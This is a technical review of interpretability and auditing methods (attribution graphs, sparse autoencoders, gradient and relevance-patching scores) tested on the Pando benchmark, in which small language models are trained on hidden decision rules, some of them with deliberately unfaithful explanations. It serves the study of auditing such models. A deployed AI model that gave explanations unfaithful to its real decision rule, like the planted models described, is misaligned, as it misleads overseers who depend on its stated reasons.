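A route traced through an attribution graph is useful only if the original model follows it too. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on the graphs for 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and measuring how later features changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. Influence over all paths also predicted a feature's effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activations did.

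But in a broader comparison, the agreement between the corrected copy and the original declined with depth. One layer after a disturbance, the two models had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), and the differences then grew with each layer. A field's influence starts at the embeddings and may have to pass through all the layers.

### Influence that belongs to no field

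In the example, 7 percent of the influence came from an error node, so it could not be attributed to any field. Two scores measure this loss for a whole graph. *Replacement* is the fraction of the influence on the output that runs from tokens through features alone. It equals the sum of the token shares, here 0.93. *Completeness* is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

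The completeness score is usually higher than the replacement score, because replacement is measured over whole paths and losses multiply at each step. If 80 percent of every node's input comes from features or tokens, 64 percent of the influence remains after two steps and 41 percent after four. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 on completeness but only 0.37 on replacement.

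At a replacement score of 0.37, most of the influence has no known source. Suppose the condition has a share of 0.20, the price 0.10 and everything else in the prompt 0.07. Rescaled to total 100 percent, these shares become 54, 27 and 19 percent, and the condition looks like the main field. But the other 0.63 also started somewhere in the prompt, and if most of it came from the price, then the price is the main field. Rescaled shares give the right ranking only if the errors affect all fields about equally.

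Error nodes may not be spread evenly across the input fields. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin. A field with an unusual format could lose its share of the attribution in the same way, while an ordinary word such as "Used" keeps its own. Pruning adds to the problem, since the nodes it removes then count as errors. On one prompt, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, compared with 236 nodes and 0.87 at a looser threshold. Computing field shares before pruning is therefore safer.

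### What fixed attention hides

An attribution graph shows what attention moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended there. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence. They suspect "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which the method can't show.

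The loss was greater on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases like this and called their graphs "essentially useless" in those cases.

In a car model, as with DePass, a field therefore gets no credit for changing where the model attends. This especially matters for the models that Zhong and colleagues trained, because their fine-tuning changed only attention matrices. If the planted rule works by changing where the model attends, a graph treats that change as fixed and doesn't trace it back to the fields.

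The graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even though a field can matter by keeping a feature off. If the model rejects a new car because nothing activated feature B, the graph has no node for B and no path from "New" that explains the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts and including any feature active on either. This again takes an extra run for each changed field.

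### Tracing Gemma-2-2B

The open library circuit-tracer computes attribution graphs for models that already have trained transcoders, including Gemma-2-2B. Anthropic credits it to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two fellows in its research programme. According to its PyPI page, users can also view the graphs in a browser and set features to chosen values to see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

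What a user sees in an attribution graph depends on how much of the graph is computed and which dictionary is used. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the graph to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes to save memory. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) used per-layer transcoders to study how Gemma-2-2B handles years, then retraced one question about basketball champions with SAEs. The SAE graph had similar features at higher layers but lacked nodes at lower ones, such as layers 4 to 7, where the transcoders had found features for time and for particular years. This one question suggests that the dictionary can determine where a year field's path seems to begin.

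Interpreting a graph by hand is slow. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate of two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. Their method, *probe prompting*, groups the nodes automatically. A language model writes four or five short prompts that resemble the original but vary its content. The program records where each feature is most active on each of them and assigns the feature one of four roles:

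- It detects one particular word, such as "Texas".
- It responds to a small family of related words.
- It is active across much of the prompt, which suggests a relation such as "containing".
- It is most active on a function word such as "is", just before the word it seems to promote.

The method groups features that have the same role and name. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotator had put 21 features into five groups, which scored 0.70 and 0.30 on the same measures. The method names each feature from its behaviour on prompts like the one under study, so the name may suit a decision about cars better than a general description would.

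Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to swap the model's answers. For example, they suppressed the groups for Indiana, amplified those for Minnesota and checked whether the model now named Saint Paul as the capital. They compared this with intervening on random features from the same layers, and on the most influential nodes regardless of group. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps at the best of several intervention strengths for each method.

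| Task | Pairs | Named groups | Random features | Most influential nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The groups capture something that influence alone does not. In a smaller test of redirecting 49 other states' prompts to Austin, the automatic groups succeeded on 40 and the human-annotated groups on 38.

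The swaps are weaker evidence about which input drove the original answer. They worked best with the groups for the intermediate step and the answer, such as Minnesota and Saint Paul, and leaving out the input groups (the city) raised the success rate by 14 to 33 points. Amplifying features that promote "Saint" can produce "Saint Paul" whether or not the path from the city's name is correct. Suppressing a group tests whether the original answer needed it. In three of the four tasks, suppressing random features reduced the original answer more than suppressing the named groups did.

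### Which paragraph drove the answer?

The closest positive result for fields comes from work on longer pieces of text. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) studied which paragraph of a model's instructions drives its answer to a question. Like a field, a paragraph covers several tokens and should get one score.

Der and colleagues worked with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Their *turn-averaged SAE* doesn't read single tokens. It averages the activation vectors over a whole span of text, such as one turn of a conversation, and learns to reconstruct the average:

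x̄ = (1/|T|) Σₜ xₜ

where T is the set of tokens in the span. Details that vary from word to word mostly cancel out, while topic and style remain. A graph then needs one node per feature and span, so a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes instead of 128,000.

They compared this with an ordinary per-token SAE and a *nested* SAE, in which half of the features must also reconstruct the average on their own. For all three, the edge from feature A in one span to feature B in another is

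W(A→B) = (1/|T_A|) Σₜ α(A,t) (d_A · gₜ)

Here α(A,t) is A's activation at token t, d_A is its decoder direction, and gₜ is the gradient of B's average pre-activation with respect to the residual stream at t. With the turn-averaged SAE, α is the same at every token of the span. Dividing by |T_A| keeps long spans from scoring higher just because they have more tokens.

For the test, Claude wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation) of 12 paragraphs, each with its own instruction, and eight queries that each target one paragraph. Der and colleagues built a graph for each query from SAEs at four layers. Paragraph k's share is

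shareₖ = (sum of W over edges from features in paragraph k) / (sum of W over edges from features in all 12 paragraphs)

They computed the same share for a neutral query, which asked the model to write a few sentences to the reader, and subtracted it from the share for the targeted query. Each table cell gives the target paragraph's share with the neutral query, in percent, followed by the change with the targeted query, in percentage points.

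| Query about | Turn-averaged | Per-token | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's name and creator | 20.2 (+1.8) | 21.8 (+1.9) | 22.7 (+1.9) |
| Feeling hopeless | 6.2 (+1.0) | 5.7 (+0.9) | 5.8 (+1.0) |
| 347 times 28 | 6.2 (+0.8) | 5.2 (+0.7) | 5.4 (+0.8) |
| The Olympics in August 2025 | 5.1 (+0.5) | 5.6 (+0.7) | 6.0 (+0.7) |
| The presidential election | 8.5 (+0.6) | 8.3 (+0.6) | 8.5 (+0.6) |
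| A carbonara recipe | 9.1 (+0.5) | 10.2 (+0.6) | 10.3 (+0.6) |
| A sonnet about the sea | 4.4 (+0.4) | 4.3 (+0.5) | 4.5 (+0.4) |
| Fish near coral reefs | 13.8 (+0.3) | 15.4 (+0.4) | 16.7 (+0.4) |

The target's share rose in all eight cases, which would happen by chance once in 256 tries if rises and falls were equally likely. Turn-averaging made the graph smaller but didn't make the signal clearer, since the average rise was 0.7 points with the turn-averaged SAE and 0.8 with each of the others.

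The rises are small next to the differences between paragraphs. With the turn-averaged SAE, the multiplication query raised the mathematics paragraph's share from 6.2 to 7.0 percent, still below the 8.3 percent of an equal split. The paragraph on the model's name had 20.2 percent with the neutral query, so it probably still ranked far above the mathematics paragraph. Its lead may come from its position, because the formula counts all edges that leave a paragraph, including those into later paragraphs, which gives the first paragraph the most targets. Subtracting the baseline removes such constant advantages, but Der and colleagues report the change only for the target paragraph, so another paragraph could have risen more.

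Each query also shares its topic with the target. The recipe query targets a paragraph about cooking and recipes, and the election query targets one about politics and elections. A model could attend to the cooking paragraph because of the word "recipe", raising that paragraph's share, without following its instruction to decline. Der and colleagues don't report whether the model declined. No query targets the paragraphs that should affect most answers whatever the topic, such as those that require a formal tone and cited sources.

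The edges were tested by adding a source feature's direction throughout its span and measuring the change in the target feature. Across the 40 strongest edges in each graph from 300 conversations, the change almost always matched the edge's sign. This supports the links between features, but doesn't show whether a paragraph was needed for the answer. To test that, one could delete the paragraph, or replace it with one on the same topic that contains no instruction. If the replacement still had a high share of the attribution but didn't affect the answer, the share would be measuring topic.

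This distinction matters even more for fields. All ten fields describe the car and the question is always the same, so topic can't separate the condition from the colour. The specific value matters, and averaging tends to blur it. A language model asked to pick out a text from ten candidates using only feature descriptions succeeded 95.0 percent of the time with the best per-token list and 73.9 percent with the turn-averaged one. In Pando, however, where a field can be on topic without being relevant, Zhong and colleagues found no reliable benefit from circuit tracing with per-token transcoders.

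## The case for scoring fields at the input, without features

An auditor already knows where each field is in the prompt, so if they only want to learn which field mattered, they can measure how the logit difference Δ depends on each field's tokens. Feature scores and attribution graphs start inside the model, so someone then has to connect the results to the fields. Measuring at the input avoids this step, as well as the dictionary's reconstruction errors and the need for feature descriptions.

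### The gradient at the embeddings

Let eₜ be the embedding of token t. Zhong and colleagues score each token by the length of the gradient there, and add up the scores of a field's tokens:

s(t) = ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

S(field) = sum of s(t) over the field's tokens

This is the basic form of *gradient attribution*. One forward and one backward pass score all ten fields. The length of the gradient is the fastest rate at which Δ can change as the embedding moves. If the model doesn't use a field, moving its embeddings should barely change Δ, so the score should be low.

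However, a field can only move between the embeddings of its possible values, not in every direction. Suppose embeddings had just two entries, and the gradient was (2.0, 0.2) at the condition token and (0.3, 4.0) at the colour token. The gradient lengths are about 2 and 4, so colour scores twice as high. Now suppose that replacing Used with New moves the embedding by (−2.0, 0), and replacing Black with White moves it by (2.0, 0.1). The predicted changes in Δ are −4.0 for the condition and 0.3 × 2.0 + 4.0 × 0.1 = 1.0 for the colour. The condition therefore gets half the colour's score even though changing it has four times the predicted effect.

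A field with two values could therefore be scored by the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the two embeddings. This requires no extra run of the model, because the embedding of New comes from a lookup table, and the sign of the result shows whether the field pushed the model towards yes or no. The method is harder to apply to a price, which has thousands of alternatives, some with a different number of tokens. Scoring by the length of the gradient requires no list of alternatives, but it doesn't show the direction of the push.

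Inside the model, the length of a gradient can be a poor measure of a component's importance. *Beyond Patching* (2026) used it to rank internal components of GPT-2 Small on six tasks, and the ranking did about as well as a random one. A long gradient means that Δ would respond if the component changed, but the component may hardly change from prompt to prompt. This is probably less of a problem at the input, since all ten fields vary from car to car.

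### Relevance patching

A gradient at the embeddings passes back through every layer, and each nonlinear step can distort it. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces *relevance patching* (RelP), which leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats certain quantities as constants when it computes derivatives in the backward pass. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a model's output among its inputs, layer by layer, while trying to keep the total the same.

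| Part of the model | What it computes | What the rule holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | h / r(h) | r(h), the overall size of the vector |
| Activation function | x · Φ(x) | Φ(x) |
| Gate | u · v | half of the product |
| Attention | Σᵢ Aᵢⱼxᵢ | the attention weights Aᵢⱼ |

Normalisation shows why this helps. Doubling h also doubles r(h), so the output h / r(h) stays the same. The true derivative along h is therefore zero, so multiplying each entry of h by its derivative and summing the results gives zero, however large the output is. Holding r(h) constant makes the sum equal the output, which can then be divided among the inputs.

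The activation function in the table is GELU, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At x = −0.75, Φ(x) is 0.23 and the output is −0.17. The ordinary derivative is close to zero there, so the unit gets almost no credit, even though removing its input would raise the output from −0.17 to 0. RelP uses 0.23 as the slope instead, and −0.75 × 0.23 gives the full −0.17. For a gate, which multiplies two numbers, the ordinary calculation counts the product twice by crediting all of it to each number. Holding half of the product constant prevents this.

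The attention rule is more contentious. Jafari and colleagues list it but didn't use it in their experiments, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies it. With this rule, RelP gives a field no credit for changing where the model attends, as in attribution graphs. In Pando, fine-tuning changed the query matrices, which affect where the model attends, and the value matrices, which affect what information it moves from there. The plain gradient measures both effects, but RelP with the attention rule measures only the second.

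Some evidence nevertheless supports the rule. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares relevance scores with the effect of leaving out one part of the input at a time. On SST, a collection of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, the correlation was 0.52 for a method that holds attention weights constant and 0.22 for one that passes relevance through them. So passing relevance through the attention weights may distort the scores more than ignoring that route does. The paper also presents two networks that compute the same function and differ only in the order of their matrix multiplications. The method that passes relevance through attention weights gives the same inputs different scores in the two networks. Modified backward rules in general carry this risk, because they depend on how the network is written as well as on what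 it computes.

### How well RelP predicts patching

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP against *activation patching*, which replaces one activation with its value from another prompt, runs the rest of the model and records the change in the output. Activation patching measures the effect directly but needs a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates the same effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient. RelP does the same multiplication with the modified gradient.

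The comparison used 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to name the recipient, and the second prompt in each pair swaps the two roles. Each cell in the table below gives two correlations with activation patching, first for the plain gradient and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
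| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The residual stream matters most for scoring fields because it starts as the embeddings. On Gemma-2-2B, the model used in Pando, RelP roughly doubled the correlation in the residual stream. On Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested, RelP's correlation was well above the plain gradient's but still only 0.55.

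These figures don't carry over directly to field scores. Jafari and colleagues multiply the gradient by a known change between two prompts and keep the sign, while Zhong and colleagues add up lengths at the embeddings of a single prompt. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also uses RelP without a second prompt, to select neurons, and treats the scores as hypotheses to test.

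RelP can also score features. Jafari and colleagues applied it to the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M. The sets of features it found explained the model's behaviour about as well as those from integrated gradients, without the ten steps that integrated gradients needed. If RelP at the input beats feature scores based on plain gradients, some of its lead may come from RelP's backward rules rather than from scoring at the input. Using plain gradients for both the input and the features avoids this problem.

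### The used BMW again

Zhong and colleagues publish RelP scores for the used BMW from the earlier example, where the condition alone decides the answer. The table compares them with the average score each field gets in car models whose rule doesn't include that field.

| Field | Score for this car | Average when irrelevant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 7.85 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Price | 6.82 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
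| Year | 4.80 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Horsepower | 3.74 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Interior | 3.08 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Fuel economy | 2.09 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Seats | 1.99 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Drivetrain | 1.78 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Brand | 1.62 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Colour | 0.91 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Condition has the highest score, but it scores only 15 percent higher than price, which is irrelevant to the answer. The nine irrelevant fields together account for 77 percent of the total score. Someone who saw only the first column could reasonably conclude that the model weighs condition against price.

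The other columns show that a price score of 6.82 is slightly below normal for a model that ignores the price, and that the condition score is three times its normal level. No other field scores more than about 14 percent above its own average.

Price probably starts high partly because of its length. "Used" is a single short word, while "$37,259" is likely to take several tokens. Gradient lengths are never negative, so small scores on several tokens add up and can't cancel. Price, year and horsepower have the three highest averages when irrelevant, and they also have the longest numbers. Zhong and colleagues didn't test the effect of length separately, and these fields may also differ in other ways.

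Dividing by the number of tokens creates the opposite problem. Suppose the rule is a price limit of $20,000 and most of the influence is on the first digit. If the price's token scores are 5.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, they sum to 7.0 but average only 1.4, so the price would rank below an irrelevant one-token field with a score of 2.

The starting points matter even more for the plain gradient. An irrelevant price scores 45.6 on average, higher than a relevant condition (34.5) or a relevant colour (25.8). With RelP, the lowest average for a relevant field (7.7, for seats) is slightly above the highest for an irrelevant one (7.3, for price), so the averages only just allow a comparison between fields. Comparing each field with itself across models is easier, and the AUC of 0.90 that Zhong and colleagues report for RelP comes from such comparisons.

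An auditor with only one model doesn't have the averages in the third column. The auditor could score the model before fine-tuning for reference, but that model's answers about cars may already depend on the price.

### A field that disappears when the answer is yes

Another of the published models decides by fuel economy alone. GPT-5.1 recovered the rule "yes if the car does 32 miles per gallon or less" from ten cars with RelP scores and some of the model's own explanations. The rule predicted 97 percent of the model's answers on other cars. Zhong and colleagues print these scores for five cars.

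| Miles per gallon | Answer | Score of fuel economy | Highest other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Yes | 2.5 or less | Price, 9.0 |
| 30 | Yes | 2.5 | Price, 6.5 |
| 35 | No | 43.1 | Horsepower, 17.0 |
| 55 | No | 29.6 | Horsepower, 11.1 |
| 58 | No | 29.6 | Horsepower, 12.9 |

For the two cars that got a yes, fuel economy is the only relevant field, but it scores below price. Its score of 2.5 is even lower than the 3.4 it averages in models that don't use it. Yet replacing the fuel economy of the car with 30 miles per gallon with a random value from 10 to 60 would change the answer 55 percent of the time, while replacing its price should never change the answer.

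As with features, a gradient can be zero where Δ has levelled off, which here could happen far from the threshold. Scores would then be highest near 32 and low at both ends. The published scores only partly fit that pattern, because they depend more on which side of the threshold the car is on than on its distance from it. They fall from 43.1 to 29.6 as the car moves away from the threshold on the no side, but at 30, just across the threshold, the score is only 2.5.

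One possible explanation is that the model outputs yes by default, and high fuel economy activates units that push it towards no. For a car that gets a yes, those units would be off, and almost no gradient would pass through them. Zhong and colleagues didn't investigate this.

Averaging over cars solves the problem in this example. Over all ten cars, six of which got a no, fuel economy has the highest average score, 20.7, and horsepower is second at 9.8. But if all ten had got a yes, price would probably have come first. An auditor should therefore score cars with both answers, which may be difficult if the model rarely gives one of them.

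### Several fields at once

In a third published example, the rule depends on drivetrain, horsepower and colour. RelP's average scores for these fields over ten cars are 14.2, 12.4 and 7.7, followed by 6.3 for year and 5.1 for price. The three relevant fields rank first, but the scores don't show where to put the cutoff between relevant and irrelevant fields. Drivetrain leads horsepower by 14 percent and both are relevant, but in the BMW example condition led price by 15 percent and only condition was relevant.

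When fields interact, each field's score also depends on the values of the others. Suppose Δ contains a product u · v, where u depends on colour and v on drivetrain. The derivative with respect to u is v, so colour scores high when v is large and zero when v is zero. For one white four-wheel-drive car with 206 horsepower, the top four fields included price and year but not colour.

The scores don't show how the fields combine, either. From these ten cars, GPT-5.1 concluded that the model's answer is yes for white cars with front-wheel drive. It left out horsepower, which had the second-highest score, and the rule predicted only 75 percent of the other answers.

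### Asking the model instead

The alternative is to resample the fields, as in the definition of relevance, but with far fewer than 100,000 queries. Each randomly chosen car needs one query as it is and one more for each field, with that field redrawn, so ten fields take 11 queries per car.

If redrawing a field changes the answer with probability p, the chance of seeing no change in m cars is (1 − p)ᵐ. The table shows how many cars it takes to bring this below 5 percent.

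| Field | p | Cars | Queries for ten fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition, if the rule is "used" | 0.50 | 5 | 55 |
| Price, if the rule is "used and under $20,000" | 0.13 | 22 | 242 |
| Any field just at the 1 percent threshold | 0.01 | 299 | 3,289 |

One changed answer may be a stray error. If redrawing an irrelevant field changes the answer 1 percent of the time, there is a 20 percent chance of at least one change in 22 cars. It is safer to use 50 cars and count a field as relevant only after three changes. This procedure takes 550 queries, misses the price in the second row about 3 percent of the time, and wrongly counts each irrelevant field as relevant about 1 percent of the time.

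Anyone who can compute gradients has the model and can usually run it hundreds of times as well. Gradients from ten cars take only ten forward and ten backward passes, but 550 queries also take little compute for a two-billion-parameter model and a prompt of one or two sentences, and they give a direct measurement.

In Pando, Zhong and colleagues deliberately limit queries by giving every method the same ten or so randomly chosen cars and not letting it choose its own. When they set an AI agent to search for better methods, it proposed changing field values to see how the model reacted, and they told it that this was against the rules. The restriction makes the comparison between tools fair, but it excludes the first thing most auditors would try. Internal access also helps less as the number of cars grows. With three cars, RelP improved predictions by about 10 percentage points over using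 the answers alone, and with ten cars by less than 5.

Outside a benchmark, the most likely reason to prefer gradients is the number of fields. Leaving out one part at a time, which You et al. call computationally prohibitive, is manageable with ten fields. With 1,000 fields, the 50-car procedure would take 50,050 queries, while gradients for the same cars would still take 50 backward passes. Queries can also take a lot of compute when each one involves a long document. Some fields are also hard to redraw. Fields in Pando vary independently, but in real data a new value may not fit the rest of the prompt, such as a car from 2001 in new condition. The model's answer to an odd prompt may be weak evidence of its normal behaviour.

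Where available, queries also show the direction and threshold of a field's effect, which a gradient score does not. Fuel economy, for example, has 51 possible values in Pando. If a car gets a yes at 10 miles per gallon and a no at 60, the auditor knows the direction and can find a single threshold with at most six more queries by halving the range each time.

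## A test with known answers: small models trained on hidden decision rules

In *Pando* (April 2026), Zhong and colleagues give an auditor ten random cars with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool. The auditor can't choose which cars to ask about. The researchers then measure how well it predicts the model's answers for 90 other cars and whether it picks the right fields. The auditor is a language model, so they can repeat the test for hundreds of rules.

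### Planting a rule

Each rule is a decision tree, a series of tests that ends in yes or no. The trees have depths from 1 to 4. To build a tree of depth d, Zhong and colleagues pick d different fields at random and arrange them so that every path from top to bottom tests all of them. For example, a tree of depth 2 might test the condition first and then the price, whatever the result of the first test. Each test splits the cars roughly in half. The answers at the ends of the paths, the *leaves*, are random, except that between 40 and 60 percent of cars must get a yes.

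Assigning answers to a tree's leaves at random can leave a field with no effect on the decision. A depth-2 tree has four leaves with about a quarter of the cars each, so two leaves must be yes and two no. In two of the six possible arrangements, the first field alone decides the answer. In two more, the second field alone does, provided both branches split it at the same value.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, looked for such cases among 20 car models of each depth. (A model organism is a model trained to show a known behaviour so that researchers can study it.) For 10 of the depth-2 models and 2 of the depth-3 models, a rule with a single field gave the right answer on all 100 test cars. Some rules are therefore easier than their depth suggests. This shouldn't distort the check on fields, because Zhong and colleagues decide which fields are relevant by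 resampling them, and redrawing a field that has dropped out of the rule doesn't change the answer.

Zhong and colleagues train Gemma-2-2B-instruct, an instruction-following model, once on each of 100,000 cars, which are labelled by the tree and described using about 1,000 sentence templates. The test cars are described in wording that never occurs in training, so the model can't rely on the phrasing. The researchers keep a model only if it agrees with its tree on more than 95 percent of 2,000 further cars. About one in ten fails, and they retrain it from a new random seed. They train 20 models for each combination of four tree depths, three scenarios (cars, films and policy violations) and three explanation setups, for a total of 720.

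Training the rule into the weights takes far more work than writing it into the prompt, but it prevents a tool from succeeding by picking up the rule's text. It also makes the test somewhat less realistic. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures tools by how much they help a predictor, says it is unclear whether gains on implanted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the loss of realism in the Pando paper, but argue that failures are still informative because a tool that fails in a simple, controlled setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. That argument assumes the setting is easy for every tool, but fields with their own tokens are better suited to scoring at the input than to scoring by features.

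### Asking the model for its rule

Suppose an auditor works out a car model's rule with the help of an SAE. If the model would have stated the rule when asked, this success doesn't show that the SAE revealed anything new. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the *elicitation confounder*. To control for it, they train models in three ways. Take a model that says yes to used cars:

- With **no explanation**, it learns from the answers alone.
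- With **faithful explanations**, it also learns to add a reason that matches the rule, such as "yes, because condition = Used".
- With **unfaithful explanations**, it still learns the right answers, but the reasons come from a second tree that uses entirely different fields. It might learn to say "yes, because color = White".

A method called *prefill* gets an explanation out of a model by starting its reply with its own answer and the word "because", then letting the model continue for ten tokens.

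They also derive a limit on what access to the internals can add. Let D be the labelled cars, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new car and Y the model's answer to it. For the best possible predictor,

accuracy with W − accuracy without W ≤ √( I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2 )

Here I is the conditional mutual information, the average information W adds about the answer when D, V and X are already known. Suppose the best predictor gives a yes a probability of p without the tool and q with it. Its chance of being right can't rise by more than |q − p|, which Pinsker's inequality limits to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. This divergence averages out to I, and the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so the limit follows.

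For a gain of 5 percentage points, 0.05 = √(I/2), so the tool must supply at least 0.005 nats per prediction. That is less than 1 percent of the 0.69 nats in the result of a fair coin toss. The limit therefore rules out gains from a tool that adds no information, but hardly constrains other tools.

The limit also applies only to ideal predictors. A real predictor may overlook something in the ten labelled cars, and a tool that points to it can raise accuracy without adding information. A measured gain therefore doesn't prove that the tool found information in the model beyond what the answers already contained.

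### What the auditor receives

For each model, Zhong and colleagues draw 100 test cars, half of which get a yes. GPT-5.1, with reasoning mode on, receives ten of these cars with their answers and the output of one tool on the same ten cars. It then writes the rule in plain language. GPT-4.1 receives only this rule and applies it to each of the other 90 cars.

The prompt is the same for every tool except the part that holds the tool's output, which varies a lot. With the plain gradient or RelP, GPT-5.1 gets a score for every token, a total for every field and the average total over the ten cars. Zhong and colleagues also tell it that fields with higher scores are more likely to be part of the rule.

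With SAE features, GPT-5.1 receives, for each car, the roughly 20 features with the highest gradient attribution in each of the small model's 26 layers, along with their attributions and descriptions. That makes about 520 features per car and 5,200 for all ten. GPT-5.1 gets no field scores, so it has to match the descriptions to the fields itself.

Zhong and colleagues print part of this list for the used BMW, where only the condition matters. The top feature in the first layer has the description "code structure and related programming concepts". The top feature in the last layer has the description "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions" and an attribution of −7.44, although the model answered yes. They print eight features for these two layers. One has no description, and none of the other descriptions refers to the condition.

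For circuit tracing, GPT-5.1 receives an attribution graph as text, with a description for each feature and a signed weight for each edge. The full graphs were too long for GPT-5.1, so Zhong and colleagues kept only features related to the fields and cut the text off at about 200,000 tokens. This filter probably removes much of the information a graph adds to a list of features. If a path from the condition to the answer runs through a feature whose description doesn't mention a field, the filter removes that feature and the path with it.

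The SAE and circuit-tracing results thus depend both on the tools and on how well GPT-5.1 can use a long list or graph. Zhong and colleagues also tested the scores directly, without a language model reading them, and the SAE scores still did not separate relevant from irrelevant fields.

### Results without explanations

A program measures field recovery by searching GPT-5.1's rule for field names and common synonyms, such as "cost" for price. Precision is the fraction of named fields that are relevant, and recall is the fraction of relevant fields that appear in the rule. *Field F1* is the harmonic mean of the two. If condition and price are relevant but only condition appears in the rule, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

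The table gives averages in percent over the 240 models without explanation training. The *logit lens* translates each layer's activations into words as if the activations came from the last layer. Token similarity lists the words whose embeddings are closest to the activations.

| Tool | Accuracy | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 73.6 |
| Prefill | 76.4 | 65.7 |
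| No tool | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| SAE gradient | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 | 62.4 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 60.2 |

The 90 percent confidence intervals are about ±2 points for accuracy and ±3 to 4 points for F1. RelP clearly beats using no tool on both measures. The plain gradient clearly beats using no tool on F1, but their accuracy intervals overlap. SAE features make no difference to accuracy, and their 1.6-point lead in F1 is well within the margin of error. Zhong and colleagues say all tools except the gradient-based ones stay within about a point of using no tool, but circuit tracing scores 1.7 points lower than no tool here and 2.3 points lower for models with faithful explanations.

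RelP mostly helps GPT-5.1 avoid naming irrelevant fields. Without a tool, 31 percent of the fields it names are irrelevant. This falls to 10 percent with RelP, but only to 30 percent with SAE features.

These accuracies are the same in the paper and its web version. The project page shows slightly higher figures, such as 81.7 for RelP and 77.4 for the SAE gradient. Scoring all 100 cars and counting the ten with known answers as correct gives these higher figures (0.9 × 79.7 + 10 = 81.7). The tools rank in nearly the same order in both sets of figures.

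Zhong and colleagues tried five ways of choosing SAE features and reported the best one in their main results. This comparison covers the 160 car and film models without explanations, where accuracy with no tool was 74.0 percent.

| How the features were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 74.5 |
| Difference between average yes and no activations, weighted by gradient | 73.6 |
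| Strong activation here, but rarely active elsewhere (TF-IDF) | 72.3 |
| The same, keeping only descriptions with field-related keywords | 73.6 |
| Highest activation at the last token | 73.4 |

The keyword filter reduced the list for the used BMW from about 520 features to 137, and some of the remaining descriptions mention an item's condition. But GPT-5.1 can't tell from the list which features affected the answer. Ranking by gradient attribution was meant to identify those features, but it scored at most a couple of points higher than the other rankings.

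### Why knowing the fields adds so little accuracy

With RelP, field F1 rises by 16.8 points and accuracy by only 4.7. The gap between these gains widens as the trees get deeper. Each cell below gives accuracy, then field F1.

| Depth | RelP | SAE gradient | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6, 98.6 | 94.1, 91.7 | 94.4, 92.5 |
| 2 | 90.4, 90.2 | 81.3, 72.3 | 83.9, 75.5 |
| 3 | 70.9, 67.9 | 65.9, 50.6 | 64.5, 44.5 |
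| 4 | 60.8, 56.7 | 58.0, 38.0 | 57.2, 34.0 |

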